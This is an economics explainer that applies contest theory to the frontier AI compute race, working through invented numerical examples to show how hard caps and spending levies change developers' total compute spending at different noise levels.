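# Hard Caps and Spending Levies on Frontier AI Compute: What Contest Theory Says

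## The compute race, the two instruments and the contest model

Frontier compute is the chips and machine time that companies use to build the most capable AI models. Developers, the companies competing to lead that frontier, own or rent very large amounts of computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists three uses for it: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three draw on the same chips, so a developer that does more of one must do less of another. Frontier compute is mainly the computing power used for capability research, but published spending totals cover much more. The *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff, 2026) puts this year's data-centre spending by the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators, at roughly $700bn, which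 covers everything a data centre does, including cloud storage.

A developer pays for its compute before it knows whether it will lead, and it doesn't get the money back if it comes second. The spending can still make sense. A developer with an even chance of gaining $100bn from the lead could spend anything less than $50bn and expect to come out ahead. Rivalry adds to the pressure to spend. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, so a company that stands still loses profit whenever its rival advances. *Racing to Ruin* begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but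 added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

Regulators have several possible reasons to want less of this spending. Faster development may raise a risk of catastrophe that everyone shares. It may also outrun society's ability to adapt. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links this worry to mass unemployment and to AI systems that speed up AI research. Other harms are local. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) cite an Ohio utility that told households to expect an electricity bill increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. But they also count lost innovation and competitiveness among the drawbacks of taxing AI, and the Forum post expresses doubt that a slowdown will ever be desirable. Contest theory is relevant to how developers would respond if a regulator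 acted, but it cannot settle whether a slowdown is desirable.

Caps and levies both have current proposals. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap under which AI companies would put no more than 15 percent of their compute into capabilities research. Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a levy, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). It is an excise tax on data-centre gross revenue, at a rate still to be determined and higher for data centres that hyperscalers use.

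### Caps and levies

A hard cap limits how much each developer may spend on compute. Under a $15bn cap, a developer that would like to spend $23bn can spend at most $15bn, and it pays the government nothing.

A flat levy charges developers the same rate on every dollar they spend on compute. At a rate of 25 percent, a developer that spends $20bn on compute pays a further $5bn. It can buy as much compute as it wants, provided it pays the levy.

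A graduated levy has a marginal rate, the charge on the next dollar, that rises with spending, often after a free allowance. Suppose the first $10bn is free and the rate above that is 50 percent. A developer that buys $16bn of compute then owes half of $6bn, or $3bn. Averaged over all its compute spending the levy is less than 19 percent, but the next dollar of compute costs $1.50, and that is the figure that counts when the developer decides whether to buy a little more. (All these rates and amounts are invented.)

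Contest papers use other names for these instruments. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, call an outright limit on bids a "rigid" cap and a tax on bids a "flexible" one. The graduated levy is one form of flexible cap. It has the same effect as a hard cap of $15bn if it exempts the first $15bn of spending and taxes anything above that at a rate so high that nobody would pay it. A government could also use both instruments, and the Forum post recommends a hard cap on total research compute with a progressive tax below it.

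A levy on compute spending differs from a tax on the use of finished models, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. Their tax is a surcharge on the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that customers buy. They would exempt intermediate uses to avoid distorting AI development, whereas a regulator who wants less frontier compute wants that distortion.

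### Spending, outlay and revenue

Debates about AI taxes often confuse three sums of money. Compute spending is what a developer pays for the compute itself. Outlay is compute spending plus any levy on it. Levy revenue is what the government collects.

If a developer has set aside $20bn for the race and sticks to that budget when a flat levy of 25 percent is introduced, it buys $16bn of compute and pays $4bn in levy. Its total outlay is unchanged, but its compute spending falls by a fifth. The treasury can spend the $4bn on something else, whereas the $16bn has gone on chips and electricity. Under a hard cap, outlay equals compute spending, the treasury collects nothing, and the developer keeps whatever the cap prevents it from spending.

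The aim of the tax determines which sum matters. Faivre and Cen give three purposes for an AI tax: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. Compute spending shows whether the tax achieves the first, while the other two need revenue. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes a conflict between the aims, since a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base. The conflict is a matter of degree, because the levy in the example above cuts compute and still raises $4bn. A higher rate reduces revenue only if the developer's spending falls proportionally faster than the rate rises. But a government still has to put one aim first when it chooses a rate. The Senate staff put revenue first. In their white paper, which preceded Wyden's draft, they suggest a low single-digit rate and assure readers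 that data-centre development will continue.

### The contest

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies competitions in which every rival spends resources but only one wins. Economists have used it to study lobbying, patent races, advertising and war. Applying it to frontier compute requires knowing how much the lead is worth to each developer, how much each spends, and how spending affects the chances of winning.

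The prize is the dollar value of the lead. It may differ between developers, because one may have more customers or a stronger business around its models. In the running example, which uses invented figures, developer A values the lead at $100bn and developer B at $60bn.

For the link between spending and winning, the usual choice is a formula that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Write a for A's compute spending and b for B's. Then

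A's chance of winning = aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ)

and B's chance is the remainder. With more developers, the bottom of the fraction gains one term for each. If nobody spends anything, all have equal chances. The exponent r is a positive number that sets how strongly spending counts. Suppose A spends $20bn and B $10bn. With r = 0.5, A wins with probability 0.59; with r = 1, with probability 0.67; with r = 2, with probability 0.80. A low r therefore means much noise, where noise stands for everything other than spending that decides the winner, such as a lucky research idea or a better team.

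When r = 1, the model is a lottery contest, in which a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

The all-pay contest is the other extreme. It has no noise, so the highest spender is certain to win, and the losers still pay. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) gives the textbook terms, calling the all-pay contest "perfectly discriminating" and the Tullock contest "imperfectly" so. The difference is greatest when spending is close. If A spends $20bn and B spends $19.9bn, A is certain to win the all-pay contest but has barely more than a one-half chance of winning the lottery contest.

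Economists who model the AI race already use Tullock-type formulas. Fudenberg and Koh's leading example uses one to divide profits between two companies, and Gan applies a related formula to the dates at which developers reach a milestone. Neither choice is evidence of how noisy the real race is. Gan sets the contest's sensitivity so that three racing developers devote half their compute to capability research, and that half is itself an assumption.

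Each developer wants the largest expected profit, which is its prize times its chance of winning, minus its outlay. Without a levy, its outlay is its compute spending. The model predicts that the developers will spend at an equilibrium, a pair of spending levels at which neither would gain by changing only its own spending. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) defines equilibrium the same way for any number of rivals. Both developers may still prefer another pair of spending levels that neither can reach without the other.

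### Solving the example as a lottery

With r = 1 the example needs only a little algebra. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

Start with A, whose expected profit is

100 × a / (a + b) − a.

If A spends slightly more, its chance of winning rises at the rate b / (a + b)². Multiplied by the prize, this makes the next dollar worth 100b / (a + b)² dollars to A. The value shrinks as a grows, because each new ticket joins a larger draw. A should therefore go on spending while the next dollar brings in more than a dollar, and stop where

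100b / (a + b)² = 1.

The same reasoning for B, with a prize of 60, gives

60a / (a + b)² = 1.

The two left-hand sides must be equal, so 100b = 60a, or b = 0.6a. The developers therefore spend in proportion to their prizes. Total spending is 1.6a, and substituting this into A's condition gives 60a = (1.6a)² = 2.56a², so a = 60 / 2.56, or about 23.4, and b is about 14.1.

| Developer | Prize | Compute spending | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
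|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100bn | $23.4bn | 0.625 | $39.1bn |
| B | $60bn | $14.1bn | 0.375 | $8.4bn |
| Both | | $37.5bn | 1 | $47.5bn |

A theorem in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) confirms the answer. It states that a lottery contest with costs of this simple kind has exactly one equilibrium in which each rival spends a definite amount. For two rivals, total spending is 1 divided by the sum of their 1/prize values, which here is 1 / (1/100 + 1/60) = 37.5.

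In equilibrium, neither A nor B can raise its expected profit by changing its spending alone (own calculation). With B at $14.1bn, raising A's spending to $30bn would increase its chance of winning to 0.68 but reduce its expected profit from $39.1bn to $38.1bn. Cutting A's spending to $15bn would reduce its expected profit to $36.6bn. B's expected profit is likewise lower at $10bn or $20bn than at $14.1bn.

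B spends $14.1bn even though it will probably lose, because a 0.375 chance of a lead it values at $60bn is worth $22.5bn. B's lower valuation of the lead reduces total spending. If B also valued the lead at $100bn, each developer would spend $25bn, for a total of $50bn (own calculation).

Much of the $37.5bn goes to offsetting the rival developer's spending. If both developers halved their spending, to $11.7bn for A and $7.0bn for B, their shares of the total would stay the same, so A would still win with probability 0.625 and each would keep the savings. But this arrangement would not last without enforcement. If B spends $7.0bn, A's best response is to raise its spending to about $19.5bn, and if A spends $11.7bn, B's is to raise its spending to about $14.8bn (own calculation). Amodei described this difficulty, and it arises here even though the model includes no catastrophe risk.

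### Simplifications

The model has one prize, and the loser gets nothing, whereas in reality the runner-up in AI also has customers. The formula can cover this case too, because it can stand for shares of the prize as well as chances of winning it, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's example. A developer that cares only about its average result would value a certain 62.5 percent of $100bn the same as a 0.625 chance of all of it, but a developer that feared bankruptcy would not.

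The model also has only one round, in which both developers choose their spending at the same time. Real developers spend year after year and watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh model this ongoing race and find that how quickly one company learns that the other has stopped affects how far both go.

In the model, A knows that B values the lead at $60bn, and B knows A's figure. If each developer knew only its own prize, it would have to plan against a range of possible rivals, and the short calculation above would no longer work. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* solves contests of that kind numerically, because no formula for the equilibrium was known even for two evenly matched rivals.

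Finally, costs are linear, so twice the compute costs twice as much, and A and B pay the same price. The assumption of equal prices is easy to relax. Díaz-García and colleagues give each rival its own cost per unit, and their solution depends only on the ratio of cost to prize, so a developer that pays double for compute buys as much as one with half the prize would buy at the ordinary price. Linearity is harder to relax. When chips are scarce, a developer that orders many more may drive up the price for itself and its rival, so that each additional dollar buys less compute.

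## How far spending decides the winner

The lottery example set r at 1, but r need not be 1 in the AI race. If A spends twice as much as B, its odds of winning are 2ʳ to 1. At r = 10 they are 1,024 to 1, and B has almost no chance unless it raises its spending close to A's.

### Where the formula comes from

Economists have derived the Tullock formula, which can look arbitrary, from simpler assumptions about luck. *Microfounded Contest Design* (Kirkegaard 2020) describes a family of models in which each rival's performance improves with its own spending but also depends on luck, and the best performance wins. The all-pay contest is the case with no luck.

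One version, which goes back to a 1999 model of research tournaments by Fullerton and McAfee, suits AI research well. Suppose developers use compute to try out ideas, every idea has the same chance of being the best one, and the developer that finds the best idea wins. If A tries 20 ideas and B tries 10, A has tried 20 of the 30 ideas and wins with probability 2/3. The Tullock formula follows if spending of a buys aʳ ideas. Doubling spending then buys twice as many ideas at r = 1, 1.4 times as many at r = 0.5, and four times as many at r = 2. Kirkegaard considers it often sensible to assume that extra spending brings diminishing returns in ideas, in which case r can't exceed 1. A higher value would need some advantage of scale, such as experiments that work only on very large clusters of chips.

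In another version, each developer's performance is its spending multiplied by a luck factor. Kirkegaard shows that, for two rivals, exponentially distributed luck produces the ratio formula. Here, a higher r means that luck varies less. At r = 0.5, a developer at the upper quartile of luck gets about 23 times as much from each dollar as one at the lower quartile. This multiple falls to 4.8 at r = 1 and 2.2 at r = 2 (own calculation). In this version, r can exceed 1 without any advantage of scale.

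Both versions assume that the developers are equally good at research. Kirkegaard notes that if one developer's ideas are better on average, the ratio formula gives only a lower bound on its chance of winning. A talented team can therefore win more often than its share of the spending would suggest, which makes r hard to estimate from real races.

### Spending at different levels of noise

To find the equilibrium for any r, suppose A raises its spending by 1 percent. Its odds rise by about r percent, and its chance of winning rises by r × (A's chance) × (B's chance) percentage points. A should keep spending until the extra chance, multiplied by its prize, is worth just what the extra 1 percent costs. That gives

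compute spending = r × own prize × A's chance × B's chance.

*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) states the same condition for rivals who share one prize but have different costs per unit of effort. Dividing by the cost converts the condition to the form above.

The two developers' versions of this equation differ only in the prize, so B spends 60 percent as much as A whatever the value of r, and A's odds of winning are (100/60)ʳ to 1. At r = 0.5 the odds are 1.29 to 1, so A wins with probability 0.564 and B with probability 0.436. The product of these probabilities is 0.246, so A spends 0.5 × 100 × 0.246, or $12.3bn, and B spends $7.4bn, for a total of $19.7bn. The same steps give totals of $37.5bn at r = 1, as before, and $49.4bn at r = 1.4.

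Total spending rises more slowly than r because less noise also makes the race more lopsided. The product of the two developers' chances of winning is largest, at 0.25, when they are evenly matched. It falls to 0.221 at r = 1.4, where A wins about two races in three. B's expected profit falls from $18.8bn at r = 0.5 to $8.4bn at r = 1 and $1.2bn at r = 1.4.

The effect of a higher prize on spending depends on whose prize rises. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found that a higher prize for the underdog makes both rivals spend more, while a higher prize for the favourite makes the favourite spend more and the underdog less. In the lottery contest, raising B's prize from $60bn to $80bn lifts B's spending from $14.1bn to $19.8bn and A's from $23.4bn to $24.7bn. Raising A's prize from $100bn to $150bn instead lifts A's spending to $30.6bn and cuts B's to $12.2bn (own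 calculation). A spends more against a stronger B to protect its lead, but B spends less against a stronger A because its next dollar is less likely to change the result.

All these figures assume that a developer can spend any amount, but data centres come in large units. In *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, Klunover and Morgan (2019) describe a lottery contest in which winning is worth 1 to the weaker rival and 2 to the stronger. With no limits on their choices, the weaker would spend 2/9 and the stronger 4/9. If they can spend only 1/9, 0.2 or 2/3, no pair of definite choices is stable. When both spend 0.2, the stronger rival gains by raising its spending to 2/3. The weaker then cuts its spending to 1/9, the stronger drops back to 0.2, and the weaker returns to 0.2. Having to invest in large units can therefore make spending unpredictable even when there is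 plenty of noise in the contest.

### Where the solution fails

Reducing noise eventually has the same effect, even when spending isn't lumpy. At r = 1.6, under the spending rule, B would spend $20.4bn for a 0.306 chance of winning, which is worth only $18.4bn, so B would do better to spend nothing. But if B dropped out, A could win with a trivial amount, and B would then want to come back.

The rule works only while r is no greater than 1 + (60/100)ʳ, the point at which B just breaks even, which for these prizes is about r = 1.47. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) contains an equivalent test, in which a rival with r above 1 stays in the contest only if its chance of winning is at least (r − 1)/r. At r = 1.6 that minimum is 0.375, well above B's 0.306. When r exceeds 2, every active rival would need more than an even chance of winning. Two developers can't both have that, so there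 is no equilibrium in which each spends a definite amount, however similar their prizes.

Beyond the limit, the developers must randomise their spending. This only requires that a company's rival can't predict how much it will spend on data centres, for instance because the decision depends on a boardroom argument that outsiders don't hear.

Between r = 1.47 and r = 2, only B has to randomise (own calculation). At r = 1.7, A spends $30.5bn for certain, while B spends $24.7bn with probability 0.74 and otherwise stays out. B's expected profit is zero either way, so it is indifferent between the two. A can't do better by spending a different amount, because it doesn't know whether B has stayed out.

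### The all-pay contest

Without noise, both developers randomise their spending, because if either settled on a fixed amount, the other could outspend it by a dollar or save its money. Because the lead is worth no more than $60bn to B, B never spends more than that, and A never needs to either.

In equilibrium, A is equally likely to choose any amount between zero and $60bn, so its expected spending is $30bn. B spends nothing with probability 0.4 and otherwise chooses in the same way as A, so its expected spending is 0.6 × 30, or $18bn. Neither can expect to gain by changing its strategy. If B spends $30bn, for example, it beats A half the time, so its expected winnings are half of $60bn, which equals what it spent. If A spends $30bn, it wins whenever B spends nothing and half the time otherwise. Its chance of winning is therefore 0.7, and its expected profit is 0.7 × 100 − 30, or $40bn.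 If A spends $60bn, it is certain to win, and its profit is again $40bn.

Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, gives the general formulas for expected spending. The developer with the larger prize expects to spend half of the smaller prize. Its rival expects to spend the square of the smaller prize divided by twice the larger one, which here is 3,600/200 = $18bn. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021) restates the known result that the stronger developer's expected profit is the difference between the prizes and the weaker one's is zero.

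In the all-pay contest, a larger prize for A lowers total spending. If A valued the lead at $150bn, it would still expect to spend $30bn, but B's expected spending would fall to $12bn, reducing the total from $48bn to $42bn. In the lottery contest, the same change raises the total from $37.5bn to $42.9bn (own calculation). The fall in the all-pay contest depends on each developer knowing the other's prize. Kirkegaard finds that when each knows only its own prize, making one of two evenly matched rivals slightly stronger increases the expected spending of both.

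### How little noise is enough

Developers can spend as if a contest were free of noise even when it isn't. Klunover and Morgan credit Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) with first characterising the randomised equilibria for r above 2. The 1994 paper has rivals choose from a grid of spending levels, then makes the grid finer. In *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, Alcalde and Dahm (2010) established a randomised equilibrium for a wide class of contests in which the rivals may have different prizes. Kirkegaard (2010) explains that, for Tullock contests with r of 2 or more, this equilibrium has the same expected spending as the all-pay contest.

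That left open whether other equilibria might involve more or less spending. Ewerhart (2017), in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, gave conditions under which every equilibrium matches the all-pay contest in both profits and total spending. *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (2024) proves that a Tullock contest between two developers has only one randomised equilibrium, which settles the question for that case.

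The threshold of 2 is surprisingly low, because a developer that outspends its rival two to one at r = 2 still loses one race in five. Yet expected spending is $30bn for A and $18bn for B, the same as when the higher spender always wins. These averages come from different spending choices, however. At r = 2 there is an equilibrium in which A always spends $30bn, while B spends $30bn with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays out (own calculation). In the all-pay contest, either developer may spend up to $60bn. A hard cap of $40bn would therefore rule out some of the spending in the all-pay contest but none in the r = 2 equilibrium.

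| r | A's spending | B's spending | Total | A's chance of winning | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $12.3bn | $7.4bn | $19.7bn | 0.56 | $44.1bn | $18.8bn |
| 1 | $23.4bn | $14.1bn | $37.5bn | 0.63 | $39.1bn | $8.4bn |
| 1.4 | $30.9bn | $18.5bn | $49.4bn | 0.67 | $36.3bn | $1.2bn |
| 1.47 | $32.0bn | $19.2bn | $51.3bn | 0.68 | $35.9bn | 0 |
| 1.7 | $30.5bn | $18.3bn | $48.8bn | 0.70 | $39.1bn | 0 |
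| 2 or more | $30.0bn | $18.0bn | $48.0bn | 0.70 | $40.0bn | 0 |

(Own calculations. Spending and profits are expected values, and totals may differ from the sum of the rounded figures.)

As noise falls, total spending rises to a peak of about $51.3bn, where B is only just willing to compete every time, then drops to $48bn as B starts to stay out. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (2022) proves more generally that an organiser who wants to maximise total effort from two unequal rivals should choose an r below 2, and a lower one the more unequal they are. Wang (2010), in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, had reached a similar conclusion for rivals who differ in ability. If B valued the lead at only $30bn, the peak would come at about r = 1.23. If both developers valued it at $100bn, spending would rise all the way to r = 2, where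 they would together spend the full $100bn (own calculation).

### When differences matter instead of ratios

The Tullock formula depends only on the ratio of spending. A developer that spends $20bn against $10bn has the same chance as one that spends $200bn against $100bn. In the logit form, the chance depends on the difference instead:

A's chance of winning = eᵏᵃ / (eᵏᵃ + eᵏᵇ).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and k sets how strongly spending counts, so a low k means a lot of noise. Under this form, a $10bn lead over B gives A the same advantage whether B spends $10bn or $100bn. The name "logit" can confuse readers of contest papers, because some authors, including Klunover and Morgan, use it for the ratio form.

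In a logit contest, a developer that spends nothing can still beat one that spends, so both may spend nothing. In a Tullock contest somebody always spends, because even one dollar is enough to beat a rival that spends nothing. With k = 0.04 per $1bn or less in the logit contest, neither A nor B spends anything. With k = 0.05, A spends $19.2bn and wins with probability 0.72, while B spends nothing and wins with probability 0.28 (own calculation). They don't both spend because another billion dollars would raise either developer's chance by the same amount, and that increase can't be worth exactly $1bn to both when their prizes differ.

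*The n-player Hirshleifer contest* covers any number of rivals with different prizes and finds the same pattern. At high and intermediate noise, at most one rival spends anything. At low noise, several may spend, but some must randomise. As noise disappears, the equilibria take on important features of the all-pay contest. The two forms' predictions therefore differ most for noisy races and much less for races with little noise.

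Whether the ratio form or the difference form suits AI better depends on how luck affects performance. The difference form follows when luck adds to performance instead of multiplying it. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, show that in contests with very many participants the additive version requires, among other things, that an equal increase in everybody's effort leave everybody's chance of winning unchanged. For frontier compute, this would mean that a developer spending $20bn against a rival's $10bn would keep its whole advantage if both spent another $100bn. That seems unlikely if model performance improves with each doubling of compute, as research on scaling language models suggests. In that case, the ratio form is the better approximation.

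The ratio form also makes a strong assumption about spillovers. Sorokin and Matros (2026) show in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* that in every Tullock contest, whatever the value of r, extra effort by the rival who is ahead makes the other's effort less effective. In the lottery example, if A spends another $1bn, B's next dollar is worth about 99 cents instead of a dollar (own calculation). Sorokin and Matros argue that research races can work the other way when knowledge spreads through imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs. A discovery by the leading developer would then make the follower's compute more productive. Changing r can't represent this, because it affects only the strength of the effect, not its direction.

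### How noisy is the frontier race?

The natural evidence on r is a record of which developers led and how much compute they used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on a Capabilities Index built from many benchmarks, and its 2026 record shows the lead changing hands. These changes need not be noise, and they are very weak evidence about r. In the running example, B wins 44 percent of races at r = 0.5 and 30 percent in the all-pay contest, or about four races in ten compared with three. The lead changes hands in the all-pay contest even though it has no noise, because the developers' spending is itself unpredictable. Release dates also cause lead changes, since a new model often overtakes an older one partly because its developer had longer to work on it.

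Knowing whether the developer with more compute won would be more informative. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model. Better methods can evidently do more for capability than a larger training run. But both models came from the same developer, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about a contest between rivals. The training compute of a finished model also leaves out experiments and abandoned runs, which are part of a developer's spending on frontier compute. OpenAI could have spent more in total while using less on the final run. Estimates of all the compute each developer controls include too much, because they also cover the chips that serve customers.

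Even with perfect spending figures, the sample of races would be small. Suppose one developer always outspent the other two to one. Over ten independent races it would win about six at r = 0.5, seven at r = 1 and eight at r = 2, and chance would often change that count by one or two. Real races also aren't independent, because much of the staff, chips and code carries over from one model to the next.

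The main problem is that compute, talent and algorithms move together, and a larger sample wouldn't solve it. Suppose A outspends B two to one and wins 80 percent of the time. Three explanations would fit this record equally well. Spending could explain all of it, with r = 2. Or r could be 1 and A's research could be twice as productive, which also gives odds of 4 to 1. Or spending could make no difference and A's research could be four times as productive. If a regulator then forced both developers to spend the same amount, A's chance of winning would be 50 percent in the first case, 67 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third (own calculation).

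Leading also makes it easier for a developer to raise money, hire researchers and sign contracts for chips, so high spending may be the result of leading. An accident that changed only one developer's compute, such as a fire at a data centre or a late delivery of chips, would give cleaner evidence of how much spending matters. Without such evidence, modellers have to assume how sensitive the contest is to spending, as Gan does.

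Finally, the prize in the model is the profit that a developer expects from leading, rather than a place at the top of a benchmark table. A developer might lead Epoch AI's index for a month without gaining many customers, or come second for a year and keep the ones it has. Luck could decide most changes on the index while spending decides who earns the profits, or the other way round, so an exponent that fits the index perfectly could still be wrong for a prize of $100bn.

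## What a hard cap does to total spending

The effect of a hard cap on total compute spending depends on how noisy the race is. A cap lowers the total in a noisy race, but in the all-pay contest, which has no noise, some caps raise it even though they forbid the largest sums. Nobody has measured how noisy the frontier race is.

In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (1998) proved that a cap can raise total spending when two lobbyists compete for the same political favour, such as a contract or a licence. The politician gives it to whoever spends more and keeps both payments. Che and Gale add that limits on each rival's research spending could also increase the total and shorten the wait for an innovation. A cap on compute meant to slow AI development might therefore speed it up.

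### A cap without noise

Without a cap, A expects to spend $30bn and B, which stays out with probability 0.4, expects to spend $18bn, for a total of $48bn.

Now suppose a regulator caps each developer's spending at $29bn. If both spend the full amount, they tie, and in the model each has an even chance of winning. For B, an even chance of $60bn is worth $30bn, $1bn more than it spends. A can't exceed the cap, so B can always at least tie by spending $29bn and has no reason to stay out. A then has to match B, because spending any less would lose for certain. Matching gives A an even chance of $100bn and an expected profit of $21bn. Both developers therefore always spend $29bn, and total spending rises to $58bn. A's average spending falls by $1bn, but B's rises by $11bn.

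The same reasoning applies to every cap below $30bn, which is half of B's prize. Both developers spend the full amount allowed, so the total is twice the cap. Caps between $24bn and $30bn raise total spending above the original $48bn, and only a cap below $24bn reduces it. The regulator would need a cap of $12bn to halve the total.

A cap between $30bn and $60bn changes how the developers spend but not how much they spend on average. With a $40bn cap, B would lose $10bn if it were sure to tie with A at $40bn, so B spends that much only because A sometimes spends less. In equilibrium, A spends $40bn with probability 2/3 and otherwise spends between zero and $20bn. B stays out with probability 0.4, as before, spends $40bn with probability 0.4, and spends less than $20bn the rest of the time. Neither spends between $20bn and $40bn, because a developer willing to spend more than $20bn does better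 by spending the full $40bn. A's expected spending is still $30bn and B's is still $18bn (own calculation from Che and Gale's formulas).

The total therefore jumps as the cap falls past $30bn. B still stays out four times in ten at a cap of $31bn, but never at $29bn. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) explains the jump by showing that, once the cap is low enough, the weaker rival shifts all the probability it had placed on spending nothing to spending the full cap. At exactly $30bn, B is indifferent between spending nothing and spending the cap, and the model has many equilibria, with totals from $48bn to $60bn.

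Any cap below $30bn also raises B's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5. At a cap of $29bn, B's expected profit rises from zero to $1bn, while A's falls from $40bn to $21bn. A would gain only from a cap below $10bn, where the money it saved would outweigh its lower chance of winning (own calculation).

Che and Gale count the change in the odds as a loss, because the prize goes more often to the rival that values it less. In the running example, the winner's expected valuation of the lead falls from $88bn to $80bn. Che and Gale also point out that the rival with the larger private valuation isn't always the one society should want to win. A developer, for example, may value the lead highly because it expects to take customers from others. In the basic lobbying model, the money passes to the politician and isn't lost, whereas spending on compute uses up chips and electricity. Che and Gale consider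 a version in which part of each payment is wasted, and there a cap that raises spending also raises the waste.

### A cap in the lottery contest

Fang's *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (2002) showed that Che and Gale's paradox doesn't occur in the lottery contest. The running example shows why.

A cap above $23.4bn, which is what A spends without one, has no effect. Suppose the cap is a lower amount, m, and A spends all of it. B's condition from the first section then becomes

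60m / (m + b)² = 1,

where b is B's spending. Rearranged, it gives total spending directly:

m + b = √(60m).

A cap of $20bn therefore cuts total spending from $37.5bn to $34.6bn. B responds by raising its spending from $14.1bn to $14.6bn, which offsets only a small part of A's $3.4bn cut. At a cap of $15bn, B also spends $15bn. Any lower cap binds both developers, and the total is 2m. Both √(60m) and 2m fall as m falls, so no cap can raise the total.

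B gains from the cap here too. A $20bn cap raises B's chance of winning from 0.375 to 0.42 and its expected profit from $8.4bn to $10.7bn, while A's expected profit falls from $39.1bn to $37.7bn. With a $15bn cap, A and B are equally likely to win (own calculation).

Fu and colleagues extend the result to noisy contests with more than two rivals. They find that a designer who wants to maximize total spending should impose no cap.

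### Why noise removes the paradox

In the all-pay contest, total spending is held down because B stays out four times in ten. It does so because A can outspend it, and spending slightly less than A wins nothing. Under a cap just below $30bn, B always competes, and its extra spending exceeds the reduction in A's.

In the lottery contest, B always takes part because even a small sum buys a worthwhile chance of winning, so a cap cannot raise B's spending by drawing B in more often. It can affect B only by changing the value of B's next dollar, and this effect is weak. B adds about 20 cents when the cap cuts the first dollar from A's spending. B's response to each further dollar is smaller, and it falls to zero when the cap reaches $15bn (own calculation).

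If this explanation is right, the paradox should return at the noise level where B first starts to stay out. It does, at about r = 1.47 for these prizes. Up to that point, any cap that binds lowers total spending. At r = 1.7, A spends $30.5bn without a cap and B stays out about a quarter of the time. A cap just below $30.5bn makes it profitable for B to compete every time, and total spending rises from $48.8bn to about $55bn.

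| Hard cap on each developer | Total at r = 1 | Total at r = 1.4 | Total at r = 1.7 | Total in the all-pay contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $37.5bn | $49.4bn | $48.8bn | $48.0bn |
| $40bn | $37.5bn | $49.4bn | $48.8bn | $48.0bn |
| $29bn | $37.5bn | $48.4bn | $54.1bn | $58.0bn |
| $25bn | $37.5bn | $45.6bn | $50.0bn | $50.0bn |
| $20bn | $34.6bn | $40.0bn | $40.0bn | $40.0bn |
| $15bn | $30.0bn | $30.0bn | $30.0bn | $30.0bn |

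(Own calculations. Totals are expected values.)

Some noise in the contest's outcome therefore doesn't guarantee that a cap won't raise spending. At r = 1.7, a developer that outspends its rival two to one loses nearly a quarter of the time, yet a badly chosen cap still raises spending.

The columns match at low caps because both developers then spend the full cap. For values of r up to 2, they do so when the cap is below r times $15bn. A regulator who knew the prizes but not r could avoid the paradox by keeping the cap below $24bn, because the total then can't exceed $48bn in races where B sometimes stays out, and any binding cap reduces the total in noisier races (own calculation). The $24bn limit depends on the prizes. If B valued the lead at $80bn instead, the limit in the all-pay contest would be $36bn.

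### Setting a cap before the prizes are known

A regulator doesn't know the developers' prizes, and a law may stay in force for years while those prizes change. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, argue that a government should therefore judge a cap by its average effect over all possible prizes. In their all-pay model, each rival's prize is an independent draw from the same distribution. They find that a lower cap can raise spending for particular prizes but always lowers it on average.

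Suppose each developer's prize is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100bn, and A and B learn both prizes but the regulator doesn't. The regulator should expect total spending of $27.8bn without a cap and $26.3bn with a cap of $29bn. In about 82 percent of cases, the smaller prize is less than $58bn and the cap doesn't change expected spending. The cap lowers spending in about 13 percent of cases and raises it in 5 percent, and the reductions are larger. For example, it cuts the total from $85.5bn to $58bn if the prizes are $100bn and $90bn, but raises it from $48bn to $58bn if they are $100bn and $60bn (own calculation).

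Matějka and colleagues get the same result when each developer knows only its own prize. With the same range of prizes and no cap, a developer with a prize of $60bn spends $18bn and one with a prize of $100bn spends $50bn. Under a cap of $25bn, every developer with a prize above $50bn spends the full $25bn, and the others spend what they did before. If the prizes are $55bn and $30bn, the cap raises the total from $19.6bn to $29.5bn, because the first developer now spends the full $25bn, as one with a much larger prize would. But averaged over all possible prizes, the total falls from $33.3bn to $29.2bn (own calculation).

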